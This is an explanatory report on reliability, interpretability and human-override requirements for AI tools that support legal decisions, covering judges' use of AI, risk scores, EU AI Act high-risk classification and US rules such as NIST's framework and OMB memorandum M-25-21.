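# Reliability, interpretability and human override requirements for AI in legal decision support

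## The three requirements and the legal tools they apply to

Legal decision support is artificial intelligence (AI) that supplies research, drafts, scores or recommendations to a person who makes or argues a legal decision. Judges, their clerks, government agencies, arbitrators and lawyers use it. The person still formally makes the decision, and lawmakers and courts in Europe and the United States try to keep that true in substance by asking three things of the tools and the people who work with them. A tool should be reliable, meaning that it gives correct output often and consistently enough in the conditions in which people use it. It should be interpretable, so that a person can understand how it reached its output. It should also allow human override, so that an authorised person can disregard, change or reverse an output, or stop the system.

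A tool can meet one of these requirements and fail the others. A points formula for scoring defendants may be simple enough to fit on a single page and still misjudge a large share of them. A language model may draft sound judgments by a process that nobody can follow, and a judge with full power to reject its drafts may never do so.

### Three families of tools

Risk scores, the oldest family of these tools, are statistical estimates of how likely a person is to reoffend or miss court. The developer takes records of past defendants, finds which recorded facts (such as age, earlier convictions and missed hearings) went along with a later arrest or missed hearing, and gives each fact a weight. For a new defendant, an officer enters the same facts, and the software combines the weights into a number or a band such as "medium". Judges and parole boards see the result when they decide on bail,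 a sentence or release from prison. The estimate is narrower than its name suggests, because the records hold arrests, convictions and missed court dates but not offences that nobody reported.

Language models are AI systems trained on text to write answers, summaries and drafts. Some are general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Others are part of legal research services, which search a database of cases and statutes and then write an answer from the results. US federal judges are trying such tools for jury instructions, procedural histories and questions to ask at hearings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026). The characteristic fault of language models is hallucination, which means output that states a false fact, invents a source, or cites a real source for a claim it does not support.

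The remaining tools sort, transcribe or search files. Spain's LexNET, through which lawyers file documents with the courts, scans each document for names and other identifiers and fills in the routing form that lawyers used to complete by hand. Switzerland's Chat-TF removes names from a query before it goes to an outside chatbot and restores them in the answer. Some of this court software does not use AI. The Council of Europe's *Which part of judicial activity must remain irreducibly human?* distinguishes traditional automation, which follows rules that people wrote in advance, from AI, which produces probabilistic estimates and so needs closer monitoring.

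The Spanish and Swiss tools come from a public register kept by the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ). CEPEJ is part of the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation, which is separate from the EU. CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) lists 176 tools in the register, 51 of them added in 2025. CEPEJ classes 33 of the new tools as decision support, which ranges from summarising texts to calculating compensation, and 25 as information and assistance, with many in both categories. Only two of the 51 predict the outcome of a lawsuit, and no category is specific to scoring defendants. CEPEJ had no reports of court systems deciding cases without human supervision. It also had no evidence that AI makes justice fairer or decisions more accurate, though it noted reports that legal work goes faster.

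### How widely judges use them

The most careful figures on judges' use of AI come from the US federal courts. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues divided 1,738 federal judges into bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, drew about 29 percent of each group at random, and surveyed the resulting 502 judges by email in December 2025. According to Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026), Linna believes this is the first study of judges' AI use based on a random sample of federal judges. Earlier surveys relied on people who chose to take part.

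Of the 502 judges, 112 replied, or 22.3 percent. More than 60 percent of them had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work. Headlines repeat this figure, but it includes judges who use a tool "rarely". Only 22.4 percent used one weekly or daily, and 38.4 percent had never used any. In a later question, 51 percent ticked "I don't use AI in my work", including fifteen judges who had just reported using a listed tool, three of them every week. The most common use by far was legal research, at 30 percent. Two out of 110 judges used AI to draft orders, opinions or other case documents.

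The survey's reported margin of error is about nine percentage points for the whole sample, so on sampling error alone the true share of federal judges who have tried a tool is somewhere between 53 and 70 percent. Nonresponse is a bigger concern, because nearly four in five of the judges did not answer, and those who use AI may have been more willing to reply than the rest, or more reluctant to admit using it. Only six appeals judges responded, too few to support any figure for that group. All twelve tools were language-model products, so the results don't apply to risk scores. In some US states, judges receive risk scores because a statute or court policy puts them in the file, whatever the judge thinks of AI.

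Reported AI use is higher in Brazil than in the US. Veja's *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* reports that the National Council of Justice, which administers Brazil's courts, surveyed 1,041 judges and found that 84 percent use AI at work, up from 13.3 percent in 2024. Two thirds of those users have it draft procedural documents. Timing may explain part of the gap with the US, since Jaitley and colleagues collected their answers a year before the Brazilian results appeared. Workload probably matters too, because some 19,000 Brazilian judges face a backlog of 83 million cases. UNESCO (2024) cites its own 2023 survey of judges and other court professionals, in which 44 percent already used AI tools for work, but only 9 percent said that their organisation had issued guidelines or offered training.

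### A small claim and a sentence

Two invented cases illustrate the requirements. In one, a tenant sues a former landlord in a small-claims court for the return of a 900-euro deposit, and the landlord answers that the tenant ruined the kitchen floor. The file holds the lease, photographs, a repair invoice and some emails. A drafting tool built on a language model takes the whole file and produces a proposed judgment that summarises the evidence, cites two earlier decisions and awards the tenant 600 euros. The judge can sign it, edit it, or discard it and write another. Such tools are close to being used in practice. CEPEJ's register includes a Bulgarian model that generates draft judicial acts from binding case law and from decisions that senior judges selected.

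In the other case, a judge must sentence a man for burglary and may choose anything from probation to three years in prison. The report on the man's background gives him a risk score of 7 out of 10, labeled "high". According to the developer's manual, a 7 corresponds to a 45 percent chance of rearrest within two years.

### What each requirement means

Reliability covers accuracy, consistency and, for scores, calibration, though people often use "reliable" to mean only "accurate". Accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct, and consistency is whether the same input gives the same output. A tool that makes the same mistake every time is consistent but not accurate. A language model usually picks each next word partly by chance, so the tenant's file might yield 600 euros on Monday and 400 on Tuesday. The risk formula always returns the same number for the same entries, though two officers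 may enter the same man's history differently.

Calibration concerns stated probabilities. A score is calibrated if, among all the people to whom it assigns a probability *p*, a share *p* turn out to have the outcome:

P(rearrest | score = *p*) = *p*

If the manual is right, police will rearrest about 45 of every 100 people who score a 7. If they rearrest only 25, the score overstates the risk, even if people who score a 7 are still rearrested more often than people who score a 3. Calibration alone doesn't make a tool useful. If police rearrest 30 percent of all defendants, a tool that gives every defendant a 30 percent risk is perfectly calibrated but can't help a judge tell them apart. Accuracy alone is not enough either, since a tool that predicts no rearrest for anyone would be right 70 percent of the time.

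The correctness of a draft judgment has several parts. Anyone can look up whether a cited case exists, but checking whether it supports the point in question takes longer. In a speech covered by Business Standard's *AI can do boring work, decisions must belong to judges*, D Y Chandrachud, a former Chief Justice of India, said that a reader can catch a non-existent citation in half a minute, while a real judgment with an invented paragraph will get past any casual check. Slanted output is even harder to spot, because every source in it could be genuine. Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell, quoted in Butler (2026), *Reimagining justice*, suspects that a model asked for the law on employment discrimination may lean towards employers, because the large firms that defend them publish more articles. One judge told Jaitley and colleagues of a clerk who had AI write a memo out of curiosity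 and found that ten of its eleven cases were fake, but one memo from one unnamed tool doesn't show how often such errors occur.

Interpretability is how far a person can understand how a tool reached its output, and an explanation is an account of how it did so. A legal reason, by contrast, justifies a decision. Suppose the draft for the tenant contains the sentence "the photographs show ordinary wear, so the landlord has not proved damage". That is a legal reason, and it may be a good one, but it does not describe the calculations that produced it, and the model might have written something equally fluent for the landlord. A judge who has studied the photographs and agrees can adopt the reason without knowing anything about the model. In the burglary case, the developer can fully explain the score of 7, including the two points for being under 25, but that explanation does not settle whether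 a man's youth is a proper ground for a longer sentence. Even a simple formula is opaque to the defendant if the company that owns it will not disclose the weights.

The person using the tool exercises human override before the decision takes effect. An appeal comes later and goes to a different judge, and a party has to notice the problem, pay for the challenge and meet the deadline. The ABA Journal describes a Georgia appeals court that overturned a divorce decree because the trial judge's order relied on fake case law. The trial judge could have exercised an override by striking out the fake cases before signing the order. The delay matters more in the burglary case, since the man may be in prison while his appeal is pending.

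A person with the power to override an AI tool may not use that power, either for lack of time or because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* covers interviews with thirteen early-adopting US judges, chosen for their enthusiasm. Several treated AI like an intern and delegated only questions whose general answer they already knew. Some had given up on it for legal research because checking the output used up the time it saved. Of the Brazilian judges, 97.1 percent say they always review what the tools produce, and 91.7 percent say they finish their tasks faster. Both can be true if reviewing a draft takes less time than writing one, but the figures are self-reported, and a judge affected by automation bias could mistake a quick review for a thorough one.

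### Why courts raise the stakes

Many professions now check machine drafts, but courts differ because a judge owes the parties reasons. The losing party needs those reasons to decide whether to appeal, and the appeals court needs them to review the result. Chandrachud describes a judgment as an exercise of public power by someone who has taken an oath, gives reasons and answers for them on appeal. If a judge signs reasons that a model wrote and that played no part in the judge's own thinking, the parties receive what looks like a proper judgment but doesn't give the actual reasons they won or lost. A judge's errors also have wider effects than a lawyer's. Judge Scott Schlegel of Louisiana told the ABA Journal that lawyers' mistakes lead to sanctions or a dismissed pleading, but "when judges do it, it becomes the law".

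Judicial independence means that nobody outside the court may steer how a judge decides a case. Software complicates this because people outside the court build it. Spain's justice ministry provides LexNET, and private companies supply most of the language models that judges use. Whoever writes a drafting tool's instructions, or chooses the case law behind it, influences every draft. Bulgaria has senior judges choose this case law, which keeps the executive out but gives those judges new influence over their junior colleagues. *Ce se întâmplă dacă judecătorul îți soluționează dosarul cu ajutorul inteligenței artificiale* (Pușcaș, 2026) reports new Council of Europe standards that would let only the judicial authorities approve AI tools and would leave each judge free to refuse them. That freedom is broader than override, which applies only when the judge is using the tool. In England and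 Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (October 2026) commits the courts to AI that supports judicial decisions without replacing them.

Errors are harder to undo when a tool affects someone's liberty. A later court can order repayment of the few hundred euros wrongly awarded in the deposit case, but nobody can return eighteen months in prison. Chandrachud argues that a probability score must never determine a person's liberty, since a bail decision has to consider the individual before the court. India's draft rules for its courts, which the Supreme Court's AI committee published in June 2026, would prohibit AI assessments of bail risk outright while allowing transcription, translation and research. Defenders of risk scores reply that judges without them also make predictions, silently and by instinct, and that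 a formula's predictions can be tested against what happened. The strength of that reply depends on whether anyone does the testing and on how judges use the scores.

### One regulation and many rules

The European Union relies mainly on a single regulation, the AI Act, which classifies many AI tools for judges as high-risk and requires testing, documentation and human oversight for high-risk systems. According to CEPEJ, the main duties begin in December 2027, after a postponement. The United States has no equivalent regulation. Risk scores and drafting tools there are subject to constitutional due process, rules of evidence such as Rule 702 (which admits expert testimony only if it is shown to be reliable), state statutes, professional ethics rules and the orders of individual courts. California, Illinois and Arizona have each issued guidance for their own courts, and judicial codes of conduct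 forbid judges to let AI make decisions, according to Law360 Pulse's *What's Holding Back More Judges From Using AI*. A national rule looks unlikely soon. In late 2026 the federal judiciary was moving towards shelving its project on AI rules amid complaints about the burden on litigators and disagreement over how to define AI, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

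## Which legal tools the EU AI Act treats as high-risk

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates uses of AI and has no separate chapter for legal software. A legal tool is high-risk when its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider specifies, matches a use listed in Annex III. The annex has eight headings, including law enforcement and the administration of justice. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer, such as a court, uses a system under its own authority. High-risk systems are legal, but the provider must test and document them, and the deployer must assign competent people to oversee them.

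A high-risk tool remains high-risk even if a judge reviews its output. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement cannot change what a system is for, and Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight of systems that are already high-risk. A provider therefore cannot avoid the classification by writing "a judge must approve every draft" into the manual.

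The European Commission published these draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*. It does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December 2026, so the classifications below are provisional. Even final guidelines will not bind the Court of Justice of the EU, which has final authority to interpret the Act.

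### Assisting a judicial authority

Point 8(a) of Annex III covers AI that a judicial authority, or someone acting on its behalf, uses to help research and interpret facts and law, or to help apply the law to the facts of a case. It also covers similar use in alternative dispute resolution (settling disputes outside the courts).

A judicial authority is, roughly, an independent body established by law with the power to make binding decisions in the administration of justice. This includes courts but not the offices that manage them, nor competition or data protection authorities, even when those authorities decide disputes. An agency's tool can still be high-risk under another heading, for example if it assesses claims for essential public benefits or helps officials examine asylum applications. The phrase "on behalf of" extends the rule to people commissioned by a court, so it may cover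 a psychologist who uses AI to analyse the file for a court-ordered report, but it doesn't cover an expert hired by one of the parties.

The Act refers to help with interpreting the law "and" applying it, which could mean that a tool must do both to be high-risk. The European Commission treats either as enough, reasoning that each kind of help matters greatly to individual decisions. A provider whose tool only interprets statutes could use the Act's wording to argue against that reading.

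"Research" also has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. A tool falls under point 8(a) when it interprets the sources, resolves an ambiguity or draws a legal conclusion, for instance by suggesting which precedents fit the facts. Finding and organising documents does not count, because a search engine that returns cases on rental deposits leaves the legal reasoning to the judge.

For dispute resolution outside the courts, classification depends on whether the outcome has legal effect. Arbitration is the clearest case, since an arbitral award generally binds the parties much as a judgment does. Mediation that ends in a voluntary agreement usually falls outside the high-risk category. The outcome needs to bind only one side, as in consumer schemes whose decisions bind the trader but not the consumer.

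### The exceptions and the profiling rule

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system that Annex III would otherwise make high-risk if the system meets any one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories or detecting duplicates.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, such as the wording of a finished text.
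- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and neither replaces nor influences the completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing or linking files.

The European Commission interprets all four exceptions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. A tool that ranks evidence, or labels it "useful" or "less useful", goes beyond a narrow procedural task. A preparatory tool may give the decision-maker general information, such as references to the relevant provisions, but not a recommendation on the case. A tool that improves a judge's text may clarify it but may not alter anyone's legal position.

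No authority has to approve an exemption in advance. The provider assesses its own system, writes down why the condition applies and why the system does no profiling, and registers the system in an EU database. Neither the provider nor the court then has the duties that come with high-risk status. National authorities can demand the written assessment, order corrections and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. A court buying a tool can look it up in the database, where an entry shows that the provider has claimed an exemption. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, cut two items from the information providers must register.

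None of the four exceptions applies to a tool that profiles people. Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something personal about an individual, such as reliability, behaviour or economic situation. A program that extracts the tenant's name and address from the deposit file handles personal data but does not profile the tenant. A program that uses the emails to estimate the tenant's trustworthiness probably does.

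The person profiled may also be the decision-maker. One of the Commission's examples is a recruitment tool that looks for departures from earlier hiring patterns and, in doing so, evaluates the recruiters. Because this is profiling, the tool does not qualify for the exception for detecting patterns. By the same logic, software that compares sentences across a court might qualify, but not if it profiles each judge's severity.

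### How the Commission classifies court tools

The European Commission has published worked examples for the justice system, most of which include a feature that would change the answer.

| Tool | Classification | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting judgments, including in small claims | High-risk, with no exception | Limiting the tool to polishing a judge's own draft |
| Choosing precedents and statutes by analysing the facts | High-risk, with no exception | Searching only by keyword or area of law |
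| Keyword search | Outside point 8(a) | Selecting sources by analysing the facts |
| Transcribing hearings | Outside point 8(a) | Summarising or selecting the key arguments |
| Assigning cases by specialisation, workload and holidays | Outside point 8(a) | Assessing jurisdiction, or whether a panel should hear the case |
| Sorting incoming claims by type | Exempt as a narrow procedural or preparatory task | Recommending whether a claim is admissible |
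| Proofreading a judge's draft | Exempt as an improvement, if covered at all | Changing the content |
| Checking a judge's draft for unanswered factual questions | Exempt as an improvement | Suggesting answers or assessing credibility |

The deposit case from the previous section falls in the first row. It closely resembles the Commission's example of a drafting tool for small claims, which is too close to the decision for any exception to apply. Spain's LexNET, with its automatic routing forms, resembles another of the Commission's examples, a tool that extracts parties' and lawyers' names to support clerical work. The Commission would exempt that extraction as a narrow procedural task even if point 8(a) covered it.

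Classification depends strictly on a tool's purpose. Transcription software falls outside point 8(a) because its purpose is to record speech, even though the Commission accepts that a transcript may become part of the evidence and that mistakes in it may affect fundamental rights. For example, a tenant could lose the case if the software drops the "not" from "I did not damage the floor". A tool that condenses a hearing into each side's main arguments would probably be covered, even if it made fewer mistakes than the transcription software.

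The guidelines' treatment of search is harder to reconcile with the rest of the document. The Commission exempts a public case-law database that accepts questions in ordinary language and summarises both decisions and search results, because it considers this a narrow procedural task. But it also says that ranking input data usually goes beyond such a task, and that a tool which identifies the relevant legal aspects and summarises a text is likely to be high-risk. Case-law databases of this kind normally rank their results, and any summary involves choosing what matters. The best reconciliation is probably that the database answers questions about the law in general, while a high-risk tool starts from the facts of a pending case, although a judge could type those facts into the database too.

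The exemption for software that checks for unanswered factual questions applies only once the judge has written a draft, because until then there is no completed activity to improve. If the same software listed the issues to decide before the judge began, the provider would have to show that the list was merely preparatory. That would be difficult because a list of issues can steer the whole judgment.

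### Why connected modules count as one system

Much court software consists of several modules. The European Commission describes a system for repetitive cases that extracts the facts from each claim and groups similar claims, searches past decisions for reasoning patterns, and suggests text for the new decision. The grouping module alone could qualify as preparatory, but the Commission assesses the modules together and treats the combination as high-risk.

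One reason is to stop providers from evading the rules by splitting a drafting tool into pieces that each look harmless. Another is that influence builds up from one step to the next. Suppose the grouping module places the tenant's claim among cases of deliberate damage. The search then returns decisions that landlords won, and the text module proposes to dismiss the claim. The modules together shaped the result, though none decided the case alone. The same principle applies to AI agents that carry out a chain of linked actions.

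A function stays exempt if it is separable and does not contribute to the output that influences the case. For example, software that anonymises published judgments does not become high-risk just because a vendor sells it with a drafting tool.

### A judge who uses a general chatbot

Suppose the judge in the deposit case has no court-approved drafting tool, pastes the file into a general chatbot and asks for a judgment. The developer did not build the chatbot for courts, so whether it counts as high-risk depends first on how the developer presents it. According to DLA Piper (2026), an international law firm, the draft guidelines in effect presume that an AI system marketed for many purposes has high-risk purposes too, unless the provider clearly and consistently excludes them across all its documentation. A line in the terms of service may not be enough. Many providers advertise their chatbots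 for legal research or public-sector decisions, and DLA Piper warns that the standard may be hard to meet. A developer that does not meet it would have the duties of a high-risk provider, and the court would be the deployer.

If a developer has properly excluded high-risk uses of a general-purpose tool, an organisation that puts the tool to such a use can itself become the provider under Article 25 and take on the provider's duties (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?*, 2026). So can an organisation that puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system or substantially modifies it. For example, a justice ministry that buys a high-risk drafting tool and issues it under the ministry's name would take on these duties.

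In the case of the judge with the chatbot, the court, or perhaps the judge personally, would have to do a developer's testing and documentation for a model that neither of them built. The European Union addressed part of this problem in 2026. When someone else becomes the provider, the original provider must now supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and how the system fails, and give access for testing. That duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, so the developers most likely to pass responsibility to the court owe it no help.

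Some questions to a chatbot do not make its use high-risk. A judge who asks for the deadline for suing over a deposit wants general information, and the Commission treats supplying such information to officials as a preparatory task. Asking how the deadline applies to a particular tenant comes closer to applying the law to the facts. The developer sees only the text and usually cannot tell whether a judge, a law student or the tenant typed it.

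Supervision also depends on how a system is used. The AI Office, an enforcement body within the Commission, has exclusive power over most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, but the 2026 amendments leave AI for the administration of justice to national authorities.

### A law firm's own tool

A lawyer can use the same drafting software on the same lease and photographs without bringing it under point 8(a) because, the European Commission reasons, parties and their representatives do not act on behalf of a judicial authority. A firm can therefore build a tool that researches the law, predicts the outcome and writes the tenant's claim without the tool being high-risk under the justice heading. The judge still has to weigh the claim and the landlord can contest it, but this protection is weaker if the landlord has no lawyer and the judge has little time.

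If a vendor offers one research product to both law firms and courts, the product's intended purpose includes use by judges. A product that analyses the facts of cases would then be high-risk even if the vendor sold it mainly to lawyers. The vendor could offer courts a separate, high-risk edition, or exclude courts as customers and make sure its marketing matches.

The other complication arises when a lawyer sits as an arbitrator. If a partner uses the firm's tool to draft a binding award, the tool is assisting the person who decides the dispute. The Commission's examples of dispute resolution bodies include arbitration institutions, mediation centres and complaints boards, but it is unclear whether an arbitrator whom the parties appoint directly, without an institution, also counts.

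### A reoffending score

The burglary score falls mainly under the law enforcement heading. Point 6(d) of Annex III covers AI that law enforcement authorities use to assess a person's risk of offending or reoffending. The European Commission counts criminal courts as both law enforcement and judicial authorities for this purpose, because the Act takes its definition of law enforcement authorities from the EU directive on data protection in policing and criminal justice. Scores for judges, probation officers and prisons are therefore all high-risk. None can use the exceptions in Article 6(3), because a risk score evaluates a person. The same applies under point 6(a) to a tool that estimates the danger of repeated partner violence for a criminal court considering a restraining order.

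Article 5(1)(d) bans AI that predicts whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or an assessment of personality traits. It does not cover AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. The ban has applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, so the postponement of the high-risk rules does not affect it.

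The points formula behind the burglar's score only profiles him, but the score is lawful because of his conviction, a verifiable fact independent of the formula. The Commission applies the same reasoning to people detained on suspicion of an offence. The ban could apply if police used the formula to rank residents who are not suspected of anything. Legality therefore depends largely on the word "solely" in the ban, and the argument for it would weaken if judges adopted scores without assessing the case themselves.

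This analysis assumes that the score comes from an AI system, which is the first condition in the Commission's general principles. A paper checklist whose weights officials chose by hand would probably not qualify as one, so the burglar could receive the same 7, with the same effect on his sentence, from a tool that the Act does not regulate.

### Too narrow or too broad

One objection to these boundaries is that they leave out tools that can change the result of a case. Transcription software and lawyers' drafting tools are outside point 8(a), although their mistakes can end up in a judgment. Providers also make the first assessment of whether an exception applies, and they have a commercial reason to find their products exempt. Registration and fines reduce that incentive only if somebody checks the entries.

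Providers can object that the high-risk category also covers lower-stakes tools. The Commission's examples treat a template that fills in an undisputed payment order as high-risk, just like a tool that reasons through a contested case, although the harm from an error is usually smaller and easier to reverse. In 2026 the European Union acknowledged that compliance had been a heavier burden than expected, and blamed late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. It responded with more time and simpler paperwork, but left the list of justice uses and the four exceptions unchanged. Mondaq reports that the Commission also resisted pressure to read the high-risk category expansively, though the examples in that report are mostly household appliances and machines.

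The strongest argument for a broad high-risk category is that a small claim may be a person's only contact with a court, and few people will appeal over 300 euros. A small-claims tool could therefore repeat an error across thousands of cases without any higher court seeing it.

### When the duties begin

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act to postpone the main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, which are listed in Annex III, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The new date applies to drafting tools for judges and to tools that score the risk of reoffending. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July.

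The high-risk duties apply to a system already on the market or in service before 2 December 2027 only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Bulgarian courts could therefore put the drafting model in CEPEJ's register into service before December 2027 and, if they did not significantly change its design, have until August 2030 to comply. A private arbitration institution that bought a similar tool before December 2027 and never changed its design significantly would have no deadline.

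The extension applies to a type and model of system, so a provider that has lawfully sold one copy before the deadline can keep selling identical copies afterwards on the same terms.

For language models, much will depend on what counts as a significant change. Vendors often replace the underlying model, which can alter every draft a tool produces without changing the interface the judge sees. If this counts as a significant change in design, few drafting tools will keep the extension for long. Otherwise, a court could be using a very different tool in 2029 under an extension that an earlier version qualified for in 2027.

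## Which US rules apply to courts, agencies and lawyers

No federal statute in the United States covers legal AI as a whole, so the rules depend more on who uses a tool than on its purpose, which is the deciding factor under the EU's AI Act. If the Social Security Administration uses a program to help decide disability claims, a White House memorandum applies. If a law firm uses the same program to write a brief, court rules and professional ethics apply. A judge who uses it is subject to a code of judicial conduct and any policy the court has adopted.

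| User | Main rules | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies, including immigration courts | White House memorandum M-25-21 | Binds agencies but gives the public no rights |
| Judges | Codes of judicial conduct, court policies, constitutional due process | Binding, though some court policies are only advice |
| Anyone who signs a filing in a federal civil case | Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure | Binding, with sanctions |
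| Lawyers generally | State ethics rules, which the American Bar Association (ABA) helps to interpret | The rules bind lawyers; ABA opinions are advice |
| Businesses that make certain decisions about people in Colorado | Senate Bill 26-189, from January 2027 | Binding; the state attorney general enforces it |
| Anyone who builds or uses AI | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary |

### NIST's voluntary framework

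The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Following it is voluntary, and NIST does not inspect or fine anyone under it. In practice, a court can use it as a source of definitions and tests to write into vendor contracts.

The definitions come from NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the framework. NIST treats validity and reliability as the basis for every other quality of a trustworthy system. A system is valid if objective evidence shows that it meets the requirements for a specific intended use. It is reliable if it performs as required, without failure, over a given period and under given conditions. The burglar's score of 7 is valid only if there is evidence that the formula predicts rearrest among the kind of defendants this court sentences.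 Showing that the formula is reliable requires evidence that it keeps doing so as policing and the population change, which a single study at the time of purchase can't provide.

NIST also recommends that accuracy figures include false positives and false negatives and come from test cases that resemble real use. For a tool that predicts rearrest, a false positive is a person with a high score whom police never rearrest. NIST further recommends measuring how the person and the tool perform together. A drafting tool with few errors could still lead to bad judgments if its errors are the kind that judges overlook.

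NIST uses "explainability" for how a system produced an output, and "interpretability" for what the output means, given the system's purpose, and why the system gave it. In ordinary usage, "interpretability" covers both. The table of points explains how the burglar got a 7. To interpret the score, someone has to tell the judge that police rearrested about 45 of every 100 people with a 7, and that the man's age and record put him in that group. A defence lawyer attacking the formula needs the table, while a judge deciding how much weight to give the score mostly needs the interpretation.

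NIST recommends that operators be able to shut down, modify or intervene in a system that departs from its expected behaviour. Its framework, *AI RMF 1.0*, groups its advice into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. Under "manage", NIST advises organisations to decide in advance who may override, disengage or deactivate a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use. A court following this advice would name someone with the power to withdraw a drafting tool after a run of invented cases. But NIST sets no minimum accuracy and no number of invented cases that should trigger a withdrawal. It leaves thresholds to human judgment, so a vendor can follow the framework and still test its product against a low standard. NIST is revising the framework.

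### The White House memorandum on agencies' AI

Federal agencies do have binding rules, set out in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, issued the memorandum on 3 April 2025 to replace one from the Biden administration.

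The strictest rules apply only to "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact when the AI's output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as a person's civil rights, privacy or access to government services. As under the AI Act, having a human make the decision does not exempt a use. But the "principal basis" requirement makes the US category narrower. The AI Act covers tools that merely assist a judge, whereas a US agency can argue that its official relied mainly on something other than the tool.

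OMB lists AI uses that it presumes to be high-impact. The important ones for legal work are determinations about bail, sentencing, parole and recidivism in law enforcement, risk assessments of foreign nationals in immigration and asylum matters, and decisions on benefits. An official who concludes that a listed use isn't high-impact must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary.

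This presumption is weaker than it looks because it covers only AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision, and OMB does not define that phrase. AI used in hiring is also presumed high-impact, but in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, said that AI that helps evaluate applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). An agency could make the same argument about a tool that summarises evidence for a benefits decision.

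For each high-impact use, the agency must do seven things:

- Test the system before deployment against the outcomes it expects in practice. If the vendor withholds the code or data, the agency has to test from outside, for example by sending queries and studying the answers.
- Write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, costs and likely effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help to develop the system reviews it, and an official signs to accept the risk.
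- Monitor the system in use, with periodic human review, for falling performance and for possible violations of civil rights or privacy law.
- Train the people who operate it to interpret its output and act on it.
- Provide suitable human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm.
- Give people affected by a decision timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. An existing appeals process can serve.
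- Let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate.

No item on the list requires an agency to explain an output to the person it affects. OMB asks agencies to aim for models that are "inherently more explainable, where possible", but this is a general policy goal, not a condition of use.

A chief AI officer can waive any of the seven practices for a specific system. The officer must find in writing that compliance would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations, then report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them.

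Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the minimum practices or stop using the AI. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply, and some did not reply. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance entries for 90 high-impact uses and retired or pulled back four more. The Energy Department and the Environmental Protection Agency relabelled some uses as not high-impact, so the requirement no longer applied to them. The Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security, which matter most for immigration cases, had posted no updated inventories, so outsiders could not tell whether their tools complied. Homeland Security was in a partial shutdown at the time. Waivers were rare, and one covered an Energy Department document search tool that did not need it because the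 department had already classified the tool as not high-impact.

M-25-21 still appears to be in force. OMB's list of memoranda showed no replacement as of June 2026, and OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which adds requirements for buying language models, relies on M-25-21 and leaves it in place. However, enforcement is internal. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a person refused benefits cannot sue the agency for skipping the testing, but can still appeal the refusal in the ordinary way.

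### Disability claims and immigration cases

Officials in executive agencies, rather than courts, make the first decision in much American adjudication, including the large number of Social Security disability claims. The agency's Insight software reads the text of disability decisions and alerts adjudicators to possible quality problems before a case moves on, according to SSA's inventory (2024). An alert that a decision omits a required finding is hardly the principal basis for refusing benefits. The agency's medical evidence tool is harder to classify. *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing*, from the Technology Modernization Fund, describes federal funding to improve that tool as medical records grow more complex and staff remain few. If a tool picks out the relevant pages from a file of thousands and the adjudicator reads only those, its selection may decide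 the claim even though it recommends nothing.

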